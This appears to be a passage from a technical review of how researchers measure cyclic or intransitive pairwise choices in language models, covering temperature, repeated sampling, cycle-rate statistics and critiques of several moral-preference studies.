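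- *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% to 97% of items. That still leaves room for a different cycle rate. In a tournament of fifty items, changing 5% of the verdicts would change about 61 of them, and each could affect up to 48 triads.
- *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the values they favoured. The answers agreed more closely on everyday moral dilemmas than on opinion-survey topics such as crime and politics, but the comparison was between whole answers and did not test for cycles.

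### Why repeats at temperature 0 add so little

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so a 100 to 0 count is in principle a single observation. Treating it as 100 independent answers in a test of WST would give a highly significant but meaningless result.

In practice, answers sometimes vary even at temperature 0. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models compare replies to someone in a personal conflict, a non-moral task. At temperature 0, only 13 of the 20 gave the same rating in all ten repeats. Half of the repeats used a slightly reworded prompt, so the wording may explain part of the variation. Small numerical differences between runs on a provider's servers can also change a choice when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

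Such variation suggests that a pair may be close, but it doesn't estimate the choice probability, because a 7 to 3 split caused by numerical differences has no fixed relation to the probability the model assigned.

In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models at temperature 0 which of two films they preferred, again a non-moral question. Each model made 20,000 comparisons over 200 films. When they gave a model the same pair ten times, between 95.9% and 100% of answers matched the majority. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triads were circular. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which treats choices as random, to each set of answers. Verdicts simulated from the fitted models had cycle rates of 16.1% to 19.9%.

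Jee and Shaw conclude that the models' choices are more coherent than Bradley–Terry assumes. But the gap is about what one should expect, because the simulation draws each verdict at random and temperature 0 removes that randomness. Zero is a more informative baseline, since only ties could produce cycles if the choices followed one scale and each answer were the most likely token. The remaining 3.8% to 12.7% must have another source, possibly real cycles in the probabilities or the effect of option order. Jee and Shaw randomized the order for every question, so a model that always picks the first film of a close pair would give that pair a random winner.

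### Repeat counts in practice

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of how many repeats a verdict needs. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of chatbot replies on 29 tasks, 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The study did not count cycles, and its evidence is non-moral because even on the two tasks that concerned ethics, the models judged the quality of the replies, not which of two acts was worse.

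The flip rate, the share of answers to a question that went against the majority, averaged about 14%. It averaged 2.9% on 14 of the tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. On the ethics tasks, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 0% and GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27%.

Yagubyan then simulated smaller experiments by drawing K of the 50 recorded answers at random, and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

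| Tasks | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

A single answer matched the majority of 50 answers 86.6% of the time. The figure of 11 repeats is an average over easy and hard questions, so it may be too low for a list of moral wrongs chosen to be similar in severity, which would contain more hard ones. The majority of 50 answers is also only an estimate. For a pair that truly splits 55–45, it favours the wrong item about 20% of the time.

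In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in another non-moral task, in which GPT-4-Turbo, at temperature 0, judged the replies of 20 chatbots to the same instructions. With two calls in each option order, the chatbots' average win rates contained no cycles. With a single call in a random order, cycles appeared but were rare. This agrees with the calculations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of repeats, because the design with more calls also balanced the option order. The results on individual instructions better illustrate the problem of close pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots being compared differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every comparison, not far below the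 coin-flip rate.

### Temperature in practice

No study appears to have varied the temperature on moral items and reported how many cycles resulted. The closest study is *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which had models choose between two patients in 14 scenarios, ten times each at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2. It reports the share of answers each patient received, which shows how consistent each choice was, but counting cycles would require comparing every pair within a common set of patients.

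In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If the probabilities fit an order and every pair in a triad has the same flip rate f, the chance of a circular triad with one verdict per pair is f(1 − f). Under these assumptions, the rate of circular triads would fall from 11.5% to 2.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 12.0% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Real flip rates differ greatly between pairs, so these figures are only illustrative.

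The temperature-0 test may overstate the reduction, because it used 10 answers per question instead of 50, and small samples understate the flip rate. For a pair that truly splits 50–50, the expected flip rate is 44% with 50 answers and 38% with 10. Yagubyan attributes the flips that remained at temperature 0 to numerical variation on the provider's side. But the main experiment randomized the order of the replies, and if the temperature-0 test did too, a model that tends to pick the reply in one position would flip without any such variation.

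Other studies found that temperature had little effect, but they measured cultural values and overall rankings rather than cycle rates. *GYROval* found no significant difference in cultural values between temperature 0 and the setting each vendor recommends, for any of 11 models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries at temperatures from 0 to 1. The overall rankings were nearly identical, and the average country moved by at most about half a place. Neither result implies a stable cycle rate. For example, a model that picks the higher-ranked item 60% of the time at temperature 1 has the same expected ranking at every temperature, but its cycle rate falls from 24% to zero as the temperature drops from 1 to 0.

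### What a paper needs to state

A reported cycle rate of 10% could describe a model with no cycles in its choice probabilities at all. If every pair splits 89–11 in line with one order, a single verdict per pair at a temperature of 1 makes 10% of triads circular. The same 10% from single-token answers at temperature 0, with no ties, would mean that one triad in ten violates WST. To tell which it is, a reader needs to know:

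- **The verdicts per pair and how the researcher combined them.** "Ten repeats" could mean an average over ten tournaments or one tournament of majority verdicts. With an even number of repeats, the rule for ties matters too.
- **The temperature, as a number.** "Default" forces the reader to look up a setting that differs between models and can change between versions. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens belong here as well, because they can turn a 95–5 pair into a certain one.
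- **Whether the model reasoned before answering.** If it did, the paper should say whether each repeat used new reasoning.
- **How option order entered the data.** A fixed order, a random order and a majority over both orders can give different winners for the same close pair.
- **Whether triads shared stored verdicts.** This determines how wide the error bar should be.

The most useful addition is a count of how many times the model gave each answer for every pair, listed separately for each option order. With these counts, a reader can see which pairs are close to 50–50, compute the cycle rate expected from single verdicts or from majorities, and test WST directly.

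## Studies that count circular triads, and the effect of the number of items

Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triads for the largest models they tested. Pokharel and colleagues' published results imply a rate of about 2% to 5%. These figures don't show that one group of models was more consistent than the other, because the rate also depends on which items the researchers chose, how close together the items are, and how the researchers converted answers into verdicts.

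### Cycles among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. Most of the examples they print are not moral, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or the Federal Reserve raising interest rates by 2%. A few involve human welfare, such as a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or saving a child from terminal illness. Because they asked for preferences rather than moral judgments and calculated the cycle rate across all the outcomes together, the rate doesn't measure how often moral choices form cycles.

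The paper reports 5 proprietary and 18 open models, but its appendix lists 28 open ones. The proprietary models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The open models belong to the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families and range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. All came out before February 2025.

The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. If they asked ten times in each order, they had 20 answers per pair. When a model always answers "A", its answers average to an even split between the two options, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

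They then sampled triads at random and computed the probability of a cycle. This probability falls as models score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and drops below 1% for the largest models. Five hundred outcomes form 20,708,500 triads, so a rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 circular triads. A rate below 1% corresponds to a coefficient of consistence (ζ) above 0.96.

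The paper refers readers to its Appendix C for the method, but that appendix covers the robustness of the fitted utility scores and doesn't explain how the triads were drawn or scored. It is therefore unclear whether the paper counts cycles in the majority verdicts or estimates the chance that three single answers would form a cycle. These two measures can differ widely for close pairs.

The other is which triads were eligible. The researchers did not ask about all 124,750 pairs of outcomes. Their program kept choosing pairs whose estimated scores were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. If the triads came only from those pairs, they would include too many pairs with close scores, and the rate would be too high. But the program also had an optional last step that filled in missing pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions. Those predictions follow a single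 scale, so including them would make the rate too low.

The fall in cycles with model size also has more than one possible explanation. Larger models gave more decisive answers and were less likely to pick the same letter when the options were swapped. Both changes reduce the number of near-even splits, which produce many of the cycles in sampled answers. A large model could therefore show fewer cycles than a small one even if both models' choice probabilities fitted the same ranking.

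### Priority for housing and emergency care

Pokharel and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The housing cases were 325 single adults, 561 young people and 698 families who sought help with homelessness in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The emergency cases were 500 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital.

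The questions are mostly about facts, though the stakes are clearly moral. The housing prompt asks which household is more likely to need homeless services again within two years if it receives help now, and tells the model not to rely on moral judgments. The emergency prompt asks which patient should be seen first, using a standard five-level urgency scale. A cycle could therefore come from poor prediction as easily as from inconsistent values. Both prompts also let the model answer "Tie", and the paper gives no rule for ties.

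For each set of cases, the researchers first ran a complete tournament on 30 cases. They then compared a random 40% of the pairs from the full list. For the families, this gave about 97,000 comparisons and 3.6 million complete triads. They ran this larger version twice, with a new random sample of pairs each time, and the two estimates of ζ never differed by more than 0.01.

The table gives the average ζ of the two runs. The triad cycle rate r, in brackets, is calculated from ζ and the number of cases.

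| Cases | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.929 (1.8%) | 0.839 (4.1%) | Between the other two |
| 561 young people | 0.917 (2.1%) | 0.851 (3.7%) | 0.839 (4.0%) |
| 698 families | 0.867 (3.4%) | 0.815 (4.6%) | 0.793 (5.2%) |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.900 (2.5%) | 0.839 (4.0%) | 0.819 (4.5%) |

Llama was the most consistent model on every set of cases, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues measured this change with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. For the families, τ was 0.930 for Qwen and 0.880 for Llama, so Qwen's two rankings agreed on 96.5% of pairs and Llama's on 94%.

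A model can have either of these properties without the other. A judge who always gives the same verdicts, cycles included, will produce the same ranking every time. At a temperature of 0.1, most verdicts will repeat, so most cycles will too. A judge who perfectly follows a new random order in each run has a ζ of 1, even though the rankings are worthless.

But Qwen's lead in stability is mostly small. For the young people, τ was 0.925 for Qwen and 0.923 for Llama, and for the emergency patients all three models were between 0.895 and 0.897. Each figure comes from a single pair of runs. The result for families is the best evidence in these data that the most consistent model can have less stable rankings.

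Stability also depends on how many comparisons each item receives. In simulations with the Bradley–Terry model, the researchers found that when ζ was 0.5, τ was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100. They therefore recommend measuring ζ on a small complete tournament first. If ζ is high but the rankings are unstable, comparing more pairs should help. If ζ is low, comparing more pairs will not raise it, but asking each question several times might if the cycles come from near-even splits. Whether a given ζ is low depends on the number of items.

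### Three effects of the number of items

**Chance level.** If every choice is a coin flip, a quarter of triads are circular on average, however many items there are. The largest possible share of circular triads, however, falls from 100% for three items towards 25% for very long lists. Putting r = 1/4 into the formula for ζ gives an average of 3/(n + 1) when n is odd and 3/(n + 2) when n is even. Random choices therefore give an average ζ of 0.375 with seven items but 0.09 with 30.

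If the cycle rate r stays the same as the list grows, ζ falls towards 1 − 4r, and most of the fall happens before the list reaches 30 items. A cycle rate of 5% gives a ζ of 0.95 for three items, 0.82 for 30 and 0.80 for 500.

**Longer lists are more likely to contain a cycle.** If each verdict is a coin flip, the chance of no cycle is the number of rankings, n!, divided by the number of possible sets of verdicts, 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2. This chance falls steeply as n, the number of items, grows.

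The next table compares coin flips with a judge who follows one ranking but reverses each verdict with 5% probability. That judge's expected cycle rate is 4.75% for a list of any length.

| Items | Coin flips: average ζ | Coin flips: no cycle | 5% reversals: average ζ | 5% reversals: no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.95 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 12% | 0.91 | 74% |
| 7 | 0.375 | 0.24% | 0.88 | 47% |
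| 30 | 0.09 | Almost never | 0.83 | One in a billion |
| 500 | 0.006 | Almost never | 0.81 | Almost never |

The judge is equally reliable in every row, yet the chance of finding at least one cycle rises from 5% to near certainty as the number of items grows. Finding a cycle is therefore informative with three items but almost uninformative with 30. To compare lists of different lengths, researchers should use r or compare ζ with its chance level for each list.

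### Why spacing matters as well as number

Pokharel and colleagues found that r stayed about the same as they increased the number of cases, n, whereas they prove that it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n² in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced items. They conclude that the language models' errors don't follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which items far apart in the ranking are much easier to compare than neighbours.

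The evidence doesn't support this conclusion. To vary the number of cases, the researchers took random subsets of their existing cases, from 10% to 77.5% of the total, and recalculated r for each subset. Every triad is equally likely to be in a random subset, so the expected r is the same at every size. This would be true of any data, including data simulated from a Bradley–Terry model. The flat line confirms that a small random sample estimates r without bias, but this method could not have shown a fall in r.

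The predicted fall comes from widening the range of items. The proof keeps the gap between neighbours fixed, so each new item lies beyond the end of the list. As the list grows, a larger share of triads contain items so far apart that the model almost never misorders them.

We can separate the two effects by calculating r for the same Bradley–Terry model with different gaps between scores. The gaps are differences in log score, and the first row uses the researchers' simulation settings.

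| Items | Gap between neighbours | Gap between top and bottom | Expected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | 8.7 | 3.9% |
| 500 | 0.30 | 149.7 | 0.018% |
| 500 | 0.017 | 8.7 | 4.6% |

Adding 470 items at the end of the list, which stretches its range, cuts the cycle rate by a factor of more than 200. Fitting them into the original range instead raises the rate slightly, because some items are almost tied. The stretched list is unrealistic, because it implies odds of about 10⁶⁵ to 1 that the model picks the top item over the bottom one.

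Real lists of people seeking help are closer to the last row. A city with twice as many applicants has more people at every level of need, but its neediest applicants are not far needier. The researchers also chose their 30 cases to match the full list's proportions of low, medium and high priority, which preserves the range of need. A Bradley–Terry model would predict a nearly constant r for such data too.

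A better test would divide the triads by how far apart their items are in the ranking and calculate r for each group. If distant items are easier to compare, most cycles will be among neighbours, whereas r will be the same in every group if every verdict is equally likely to be wrong. The researchers already have the verdicts needed, although the ranking should come from a separate set of comparisons so that the same errors don't affect both.

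Llama's cycle rate rises from 1.8% for 325 single adults to 3.4% for 698 families, but this comparison can't show whether the number of cases caused the rise, because the families also answered a different and longer questionnaire.

The spacing between items has a large effect on the cycle rate, even with only three items. In a Bradley–Terry model, if the middle item is one unit from each of the others, the higher item wins 73% of comparisons between neighbours and 12.7% of triads are circular. At two units, the figures are 88% and 2.8%. A list of seven wrongs that runs from rudeness to murder should therefore produce far fewer cycles than seven wrongs of similar severity, such as those Wasson and colleagues used. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used include pairs that are easy to rank, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, so their cycle rate below 1% doesn't rule out frequent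 cycles among outcomes of similar value.

### One set of verdicts, several measures

Different measures can make the same verdicts look more or less consistent. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) give a non-moral example in *JEV versus LLMs*, which tests JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026. The user supplies a text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and JEV returns only a probability for each answer. Its maker, TypeSafe, has not disclosed the architecture, and Denney and DiGiuseppe could not tell from its outputs whether it is a new design or an ordinary language model behind a restricted interface. Their results are therefore more useful as an illustration of the measures than as evidence about language models.

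Denney and DiGiuseppe had JEV compare every pair among 80 survey answers about the US economy. In one of their two surveys, JEV judged which of two explanations of interest rates showed more knowledge. Of the 82,160 triads, 639 were circular. They report a ζ of 0.97, and the other figures below follow from the same count.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Triad cycle rate (r) | 0.78% |
| Coefficient of consistence (ζ) | 0.97 |
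| Minimum number of reversals | At least 9 of 3,160 verdicts |
| Ordered triples that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity | 97.7% |

An ordered triple is three items where x beats y and y beats z. A triad that fits a ranking contains one ordered triple, which satisfies weak stochastic transitivity (WST), while a circular triad contains three, which all violate it. When cycles are rare, the failure rate for ordered triples is therefore about three times r, so a 2.3% failure rate for ordered triples in one paper and a 0.78% rate of circular triads in another may describe identical behaviour.

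Denney and DiGiuseppe also tested 11,841 ordered triples directly. WST held in 98.4% of them and strong stochastic transitivity (SST) in 80.2%. The complete set of comparisons would give about 83,400 ordered triples, so these percentages aren't based on exactly the same data as the table.

The two percentages differ by 18 points because SST also depends on the size of each margin. Denney and DiGiuseppe conclude that JEV is more reliable about the direction of a difference than its size. Some of the failures may be noise, because even a shortfall of 0.01 counts as a failure of SST. JEV rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, and the probabilities moved by 0.012 on average when they repeated identical requests.

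JEV's verdicts also show how strongly errors can depend on spacing. Its options included a tie, so the option it chose could have a probability below one half. In those cases, swapping the two survey answers changed the winner 37% of the time. The rate fell to 1.4% when the chosen option had a probability between 0.70 and 0.85, and none of the 12,103 winners with a probability above 0.95 changed. Close comparisons produced almost all the unstable verdicts, the pattern that Pokharel and colleagues believe is missing from their own models.

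### Triads built to expose a cycle

A researcher can also construct triads in which a cycle would be especially hard to justify. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), from a project of the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, uses such triads to test the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that language models have coherent preferences. Its outcomes come from the same list.

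For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, forming a ladder of seven steps. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to ten minutes of the most intense happiness of that person's life. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in a clear order. After this, 100 of the 146 ladders remained.

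The models then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. Step 4 is better than step 3, so a model that prefers step 3 to an alternative should also prefer step 4 to it. If the model instead prefers the alternative to step 4, its preferences form a cycle: step 4 over step 3, step 3 over the alternative, and the alternative over step 4.

Ajayi and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each option order. This gave a curve of seven win rates for every ladder and alternative, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When the models compared steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so not knowing which step was better can't explain the failures.

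MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, the project's online presentation, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open model, compared steps on the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. The model was less likely to choose the person's happiness at step 4 than at step 3, and at step 7 than at step 6.

The pass rate varied by subject. Without reasoning, models averaged 68% on ladders about life and species, 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Within the GPT-5.4 family, turning reasoning on raised the rate for all three sizes. The smallest gained the most, rising from 25.3% to 58.2%. Reasoning lowered the rate for GLM-4.5 Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, which is evidence that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale.

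A test can fail without finding a cycle, so the 59.5% does not mean that 40.5% of the tests found one. A fall from 0.50 to 0.48 fails the test, and so does a fall from 0.95 to 0.80, even though the model still prefers both steps to the alternative. Only a fall from above one half to below it reverses the preferred answer and so produces a cycle in the majority verdicts.

Each curve also has six chances to fail. If each step independently had an 8.3% chance of a fall, 59.5% of curves would pass. The same effect makes a cycle almost certain in a long list. A ladder of four steps would have given a much better score. Repeats at temperature 0 add almost no information, so a single stray reply can also turn a flat section of the curve into a fall.

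A model can also pass by choosing the alternative at every step of the ladder, because the win rate then stays at zero and never falls. This seems to explain part of the best result, 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that its average curve is unusually flat, and only 58% of its curves had a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Always preferring the alternative is coherent, but the resulting curve gives little opportunity to observe a cycle.

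The base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no chatbot training, was at the other extreme, with only 10.1% of its curves passing. MINT presents this as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible personalities. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. The researchers calculated the base model's win rates from its token probabilities instead of counting answers, so neighbouring steps would rarely tie exactly, and even a tiny fall counts against a curve. The base model scored 0.964 out of 1, the second highest of the 16 models, on a measure of how closely each curve follows a steady rise or fall.

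### Why chosen triads and random triads give different rates

A cycle rate from triads that a researcher has chosen can't be compared with a rate from random triads, even for the same model and items. Suppose fifty wrongs fall into ten groups of five, and the wrongs within each group are equally severe. A model always picks the worse of two wrongs from different groups, but chooses at random between two from the same group. A triad can then be circular only if all three wrongs come from one group, which is true of 100 of the 19,600 triads. On average a quarter of those 100 will be circular, so the expected cycle rate for random triads is 0.13%. If a researcher picks only triads of equally severe wrongs, the expected rate is 25%.

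The ladders involve a similar choice. Two of the three items are versions of the same outcome, and the verdict between them is nearly certain. With single answers, the chance of a cycle is roughly the probability that the lower step beats the alternative, multiplied by the probability that the alternative beats the higher step. This chance is 25% if both probabilities are one half, and close to zero if the alternative is far better or far worse than the whole ladder. The result therefore depends heavily on how many of the 30 alternatives are close in value to the steps.

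The results of Ajayi and colleagues and of Mazeika and colleagues could therefore both be correct. A model may have cycles in fewer than 1% of random triads and still fail many comparisons between neighbouring steps and a well-matched alternative. The rate in random triads is how often a user would meet a cycle among outcomes drawn from that list. The ladders are better for testing whether a model responds sensibly to a small improvement. To connect the two, a study could measure both on the same items and report how close the items in its chosen triads are.

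## Studies that sample each moral choice many times

A model that gives inconsistent answers may have one ranking and apply it noisily, or it may have no single ranking. Repeated sampling helps separate these cases, because researchers can calculate how much inconsistency noise alone would cause. Chawla and colleagues did this for moral choices, using 50 possible victims from the Moral Machine. They conclude that noise around one ranking can't account for the answers, and that models behave as if they drew from several rankings. Their data support the first conclusion for only one kind of noise, and drawing from several rankings is one of several possible explanations for the answers.

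### The design

The study tested seven models with downloadable weights: GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each scenario put one character on each side, so the number of lives at stake was always equal. Many types of pedestrian appeared in several versions that differed only in whether the person was crossing legally.

The researchers used two wordings of the question, each with and without an assigned role, which made four forms of the prompt. In the task comparing jokes, for example, the role was a professional comedian. They used each form with the two victims in both orders, giving eight conditions per pair, and sampled M answers in each condition at the model's default temperature. With 1,225 pairs, that is 9,800 × M answers per model, minus any that named neither label. Models that reason before answering generated new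 reasoning for every answer.

The researchers used the same procedure for three non-moral tasks with 50 items each. Models picked the funnier of two jokes, compared the populations of US cities, or compared the half-lives of radioactive isotopes. The last two tasks have correct answers, so any inconsistency in them is a mistake. To avoid near ties, the researchers chose cities whose populations differed by at least 3,000.

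### Working out one deficit

Their main measure is the SST deficit, the amount by which a triad falls short of strong stochastic transitivity (SST). For a triad in which A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, it is

deficit = max(P(AB), P(BC)) − P(AC), or 0 if that is negative.

Suppose a model answers 80 times for each pair of three victims. A is a male athlete crossing illegally, B is a male athlete crossing legally, and C is an old woman. In this invented example, the model sacrifices A rather than B 76 times (0.95), B rather than C 44 times (0.55), and A rather than C 52 times (0.65). SST requires the last proportion to be at least 0.95, so the deficit is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30. The majority verdicts still fit the ranking A, B, C, so there is no cycle.

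GPT-OSS 20B's cycle runs from the male athlete to the male executive to the old woman and back to the athlete. If the rates were 0.55, 0.55 and 0.85, the deficit would be 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. That isn't much larger than the deficit in the first example, although the first triad has a clear ranking and this one has none. An average deficit therefore can't show how many majority cycles a model has.

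### A baseline with one ranking

Sampling noise produces deficits too. Suppose all three true probabilities are 0.75, which satisfies SST exactly. With 10 answers per pair, the observed deficit will average about 0.12, and with 80 answers about 0.04. Chawla and colleagues estimate the contribution of noise in five steps:

1. They give each victim a Borda score, which is its average win rate against the other 49. "Winning" here means that the model chose to sacrifice that person.
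2. For every pair, they take the difference between the two Borda scores.
3. They fit a curve that predicts the win rate from this difference. The curve may never fall as the difference grows, and it must pass through one half when the difference is zero. The method is called isotonic regression, and it makes no other assumption about the curve's shape.
4. They read a probability for each pair off the curve and simulate as many answers as the model really gave. These probabilities satisfy SST, as in any single-scale model.
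5. They repeat the simulation 1,000 times and calculate the average deficit each time.

The excess deficit is the observed average deficit minus the mean of the 1,000 simulated averages. The p-value is the share of simulations whose average deficit is at least as large as the observed one.

The main analysis pools all eight conditions, which could create a violation that no single condition contains. The researchers therefore repeated the whole procedure within each condition, with new Borda scores and a new curve. The table gives the median excess across the eight conditions.

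| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086 | 0.017 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0.063 |

The excess was positive in every condition for every model and task, so pooling over prompts and option orders can't be the whole cause. All seven models had a larger excess on the Moral Machine choices than on jokes or city populations. It averaged 0.063 for the Moral Machine and 0.023 for city populations. The difference was less clear for half-lives, where Qwen 2.5 14B had a larger excess (0.055) than on the moral task, and Gemma 4 31B had one nearly as large as on the moral task (0.031).

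All of these tests were significant at the 5% level, including the one for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, where the excess is 0.0002, so the size of the excess matters more than its significance. Part of the gap between the moral and factual tasks may reflect how decisive the models are. A model that knows the cities' populations will answer almost every question with near certainty, and answers that are certain and fit a ranking satisfy SST automatically.

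A second measure gives similar results. In a Bradley–Terry model, single verdicts on three items are exactly as likely to form a cycle in one direction as in the other. The researchers call this condition multiplicative stochastic transitivity (MST) and measure departures from it. Other papers use the same abbreviation for moderate stochastic transitivity, which is a different condition. The excess on the Moral Machine ranges from 0.024 for Qwen 2.5 14B to 0.093 for OLMo 3 7B.

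### What the excess rules out

Chawla and colleagues argue that neither a random utility model nor a single global ordering can explain these deficits. They define a random utility model as one in which the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Their definition covers Bradley–Terry and equal-noise Thurstone models. The usual definition is much broader and also includes Thurstone models with unequal noise, which can fail SST while keeping a clear ranking. The earlier example with one very noisy item has a deficit of about 0.25.

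The list of victims makes this kind of failure likely. Two athletes who differ only in the crossing signal are easy to compare, so a small difference in value can make the verdict nearly certain. An athlete and an old woman differ in age, sex and fitness, so the same small difference barely changes the answer. As in the bicycle and pony example, this requires no cycle and no second ranking. Cities compared by population share no such features, which may be another reason their deficits are smaller.

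Finding more majority cycles than expected by chance would be much stronger evidence, because they would violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST), which Thurstone models with unequal noise also satisfy. The appendix on the eight conditions is supposed to include WST results, but its table lists only SST and the multiplicative measure. The GPT-OSS cycle violates WST in the raw counts, but it is one triad out of 19,600 and could be due to chance.

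A researcher could make a proper comparison from the existing simulations by counting the majority cycles in the real data and in each of the 1,000 simulated sets, much as Jee and Shaw did for films.

Two further details of the method could affect the size of the excess.

The first is the use of Borda scores in place of the model's underlying scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that holds when the underlying scores are close together. Otherwise, a larger difference in underlying scores can give a smaller difference in Borda scores. Suppose two of 50 victims are far above the rest, and one beats the other 88% of the time. Both beat everyone else, so their Borda scores differ by only 0.016. Two victims in the middle of the ranking, one of whom beats the other 73% of the time, can differ by 0.24. The curve has to give the second pair at least as high a probability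 as the first, although its true probability is lower. The simulated noise is therefore wrong for such pairs, and the error could raise or lower the excess. The error matters most when M is small, because the excess is then the difference between two much larger numbers. Simulating answers from a known Bradley–Terry model and running the whole test on them would show how often the test gives a false alarm.

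The second detail is how the random letters used as labels are drawn. In the procedure Chawla and colleagues print, the program draws them once per pair, before it goes through the prompts and option orders. If a model prefers "A" to "Q", every repeat of that question in a given condition is biased in the same direction. The bias would vary from pair to pair, but more repeats would not average it out, and it would appear in the baseline as real inconsistency. The researchers say the test could be repeated with fixed labels, but they concentrated on prompts and option order. Drawing new letters for every answer would avoid the problem.

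### Several rankings in one model

To explain the inconsistency, Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each answer arises in three steps. The model first draws one of up to five sets of scores, called components, with fixed weights. With some probability α it then ignores the scores and flips a coin. Otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability of picking x over y is therefore

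P(xy) = Σ wₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × sₖ(x)/(sₖ(x) + sₖ(y))],

where wₖ is the weight of component k and sₖ(x) is the score it gives to x. Every component has its own ranking, but the average over components can contain a cycle, just as the adviser's choice of meeting places did. The coin flips represent questions that the model finds too hard to settle.

The researchers fit the mixture with a Bayesian method whose prior lets most of the weight fall on a few components if those are enough to fit the data. They report the effective number of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. For the Moral Machine, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, close to the method's maximum of 5. DeepSeek may have more than five orderings, or its answers may have a structure that a mixture can only approximate by using every available component.

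Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The researchers fitted the same mixture to the human answers in the Moral Machine and found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's ranking (a rank correlation of 0.68). The second, with 26%, favors doctors and executives who cross legally over children and pregnant women. Gemma 3 12B fits neither pattern, and one of its components favors saving pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

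A component can be a group of people who share a view, but for a language model it would have to be something that changes from one answer to the next, such as which argument the model writes first.

### How well the mixture fits the evidence

The best support for the mixture comes from its predictions of win rates it was not fitted to. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the win rates in each group using a model fitted to the other four. The mixture predicted as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin flips, in most combinations of language model and task. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

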